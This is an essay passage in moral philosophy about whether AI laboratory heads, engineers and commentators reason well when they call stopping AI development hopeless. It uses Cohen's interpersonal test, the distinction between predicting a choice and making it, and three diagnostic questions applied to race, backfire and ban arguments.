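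One weakness of the comparison is that a kidnapper alone decides whether the child goes home, whereas if one laboratory stops, others may build the same thing. Cohen faced this problem too, since no single high earner decides how hard the rest will work. He imagined one member of a large kidnapping gang, whose change of heart would make little or no difference to the child. This doesn't justify that member's part in the kidnapping. Cohen thought the gang member might be less responsible than a lone kidnapper, but still couldn't say that the result had nothing to do with him.

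A laboratory head may have a better answer than the gang member. She can argue that her company is more careful than its rivals, or that AI will cure diseases. Cohen's test allows such answers, but she has to give one. She might also say that anyone in her place would do the same. Cohen considers the rich saying this to the poor, and replies that a slave need not be impressed when his master says it, since what most people would do in the master's position may still be wrong.

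A forecast can be true even if the speaker fails the test. A government would be foolish to ignore what AI companies intend to do, just as parents would be foolish to ignore a kidnapper's threat just because he had no right to make it. But the government can pass laws, while the parents may have no choice except to pay.

### Predicting a choice instead of making it

The laboratory head also reasons badly if she treats her company's future conduct as just another thing to predict. Marušić and Schwenkler explain the mistake in *Agency and Evidence* with an example from Marušić's 2015 book. A runner wants to enter a marathon that allocates places by lottery. She has an 80 percent chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80 percent chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but only running is up to her. She can sensibly plan to run if she gets a place, but it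 makes no sense for her to plan to run if it turns out that she runs.

A laboratory head doesn't control what her rivals do, but she does decide what her own company does. She can sensibly decide to pause if two rivals do. If she says instead that her company will probably keep going because of the pressure it is under, she is predicting a decision that is hers to make. Marušić and Schwenkler think her mistake is to treat what the company will do as something to find out, when her own reasoning should settle it.

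On these views, the runner should still consider the evidence. If she knows that the training is hard, she may join a group to help her keep going. In the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić distinguishes the difficult from the impossible, because the impossible isn't up to us. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* makes a related criticism of Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account, that it describes people's limits as an observer would see them, although the people who need to know those limits are the ones deciding what to do.

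Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, doubts that people need to keep prediction and decision so far apart. A woman may be certain that she will marry her partner, because she knows what she cares about, and still have to decide to do it. Her certainty does no harm unless she concludes that the wedding doesn't depend on her. Hieronymi calls this the fatalistic attitude, and thinks it suits only things that our efforts can't change. One of her examples is a genetic condition with a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but the patient can only plan around it.

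This seems a better diagnosis of the laboratory head's mistake. She may be right to be 95 percent sure that her company will keep building, but she goes wrong if she then plans as though she had no influence over it. The forecast could even be useful, because someone who expects her company to cut corners under pressure has a reason to support a law that would prevent it.

Very few people are in this position, and the speaker's power matters more here than the stop. A bystander at a final stop isn't predicting his own choices. But a laboratory head, even at an early stop, is talking about something she helps to make true or false when she says that her company's safety process works.

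### Disagreements that facts can't settle

Two engineers might agree that their company would replace either of them within a week, with no effect on the result. One resigns because she doesn't want to take part in something so dangerous, while the other stays because his resignation would save nobody. They disagree about whether taking part in harm matters when it changes nothing, which is also the question in the case of George the chemist. More evidence about the labour market wouldn't settle it.

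Other final stops contain less obvious value judgements, such as how much a few more years of life are worth or whether defeat by a rival is as bad as extinction.

An engineer may also feel entitled to her career. Cohen accepts that people have a right to pursue their own interests to some reasonable extent, even when this leaves others worse off than they need be. But he doubts that such a modest right could justify the gap between rich and poor in Britain. The right would have to be much stronger to justify adding to a risk that everyone dies, although one engineer may add very little to that risk.

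Values affect the early stops as well. Someone who would welcome machines as humanity's successors could accept every technical forecast and still deny that the result was doom. But most early stops, such as the claim that AGI is far away, are only about what will happen. The later stops are about what to do, which also requires a judgement about what is worth doing. This is probably the firmest difference between the two groups. People who want to stop AI have to make the same kind of judgement.

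### Three questions for any speaker

A person who says that stopping AI is hopeless may be relying on a forecast, an unwillingness or a value, and the words alone don't reveal which. Three questions help to find out:

1. What evidence would change your conclusion?
2. Would you change your mind if the risk of catastrophe were much higher than you think?
3. What would you support if the obstacle disappeared?

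Someone who relies on a forecast should be able to name evidence that would count against it. If they rely on a value instead, there may be no such evidence, but they can say what the value is.

The right answer to the question about risk depends on the objection. Let *D* be the risk of catastrophe without an action, and *f* the fraction of that risk that the action would remove. The action lowers the risk by *fD*, and is worthwhile if this reduction is greater than its drawbacks, measured in points of risk. The table uses invented values of *f*.

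| Objection | *f* | Effect if *D* is 20% | Effect if *D* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action would do nothing | 0 | None | None |
| It would do almost nothing | 2% | Lowers risk by 0.4 points | Lowers risk by 1.2 points |
| It would backfire | −10% | Raises risk by 2 points | Raises risk by 6 points |

Suppose the action's other downsides are as bad as one percentage point of risk. A person who thinks the action would barely reduce the risk should oppose it when the risk is 20 percent and support it when the risk is 60 percent. A person who expects it to backfire should oppose it more strongly as the risk rises. If someone says that the action would help slightly but that no level of risk could justify it, they either think its other downsides are enormous or have another reason for opposing it.

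The question about the obstacle separates people who are waiting for others from people who don't want the result. Borretti similarly asks AI safety researchers whether they would campaign to stop superintelligence if there were no way for it to go right. He thinks they probably wouldn't, because many of them believe it is inevitable and extremely desirable, and each belief supports the other.

Someone who can't name any relevant evidence, or who moves to a new stop whenever the last one gets an answer, doesn't hold their position for the reason they give. Suppose a man says he opposes a treaty because China would cheat. When he hears about inspections, he says enforcement would lead to tyranny. When he hears about limits on enforcement, he says AI is inevitable anyway. His opposition didn't depend on whether China would cheat.

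He may still be sincere. If he has three objections and each is enough by itself, answering one shouldn't change his mind. It is fairer to ask for all his objections at the start, and then ask what he would support if they all disappeared. It is also easy to say what you would do in an imaginary situation, so signing a pledge that takes effect when rivals sign is better evidence. Many people can't say on the spot what would change their minds, and someone who gives a poor reason for a conclusion may still be right about it.

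### Applying the questions

Palladium's essay concluded that the campaign to slow or halt AI "cannot possibly work". This forecast is so strong that partial successes should count against it. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is some evidence that governments can restrain AI companies, though it restricted access, not research. Someone who finds this evidence too weak should say what would be enough, such as a law that capped the size of training runs. A higher risk from AI needn't move someone who thinks the campaign has no chance, but it might move someone who gives it one chance in a thousand. If Washington and Beijing announced a working treaty tomorrow, a person whose objection was futility should welcome it. Someone who would still oppose it has a different objection, perhaps that people would die because of the delay, and should argue for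 that instead.

The man who told Claire Berlinski that "we're not gonna slow down because the Chinese aren't" was making a race argument. Evidence of what China is doing, such as inspectors' reports from Chinese data centres, would bear directly on it. A high enough risk should also change the conclusion. In the earlier illustration, a country should hold back even if its rival races once the risk of a mutual race exceeds about 57 percent. Amodei changed his position in September in response to greater danger, although the problem of rivals remained. The man's remark is consistent with either fear of losing or a desire to win. The most revealing question would be what he would want if China verifiably stopped, because someone who was afraid of losing would be glad to stop too, while someone who wanted to win would see a chance to get ahead.

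Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire is easier to test because it describes how the harm would happen, for example through work moving to countries outside the pause. One part of it, the worry about safety research, is already weaker because researchers now have stronger models. If the risk were higher, Belrose could consistently oppose a pause even more strongly. Even if every capable country joined, Belrose would still object that the institutions enforcing the ban might become a tyranny, so addressing only the worry about countries outside the pause doesn't answer the whole argument. Belrose raised both problems at the outset, so the second objection isn't a retreat to a new stop.

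People who want a ban should answer the same questions. The Future of Life Institute has named its conditions for ending a prohibition, including broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, though an advocate could keep raising the standard for such agreement. Someone who wants a ban because the risk is 50 percent should say whether they would still want it at 5 percent or 0.1 percent, given the lives that might be lost through delay. They should also say what would convince them that a ban was making things worse, such as evidence that it had driven research into secret military projects. If they take every failure as proof that the ban should have been stricter, no evidence can count against the ban.

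Advocates of a ban also need to say what they would support if researchers learned how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. Borretti would apparently still want to prevent superintelligence, because he thinks people whose work nobody needs would lose their power and that laws and institutions couldn't protect them. Someone who backs the Sanders bill mainly to protect jobs might also oppose superintelligence. Proof that AI would never try to harm anyone wouldn't answer either person's main objection.
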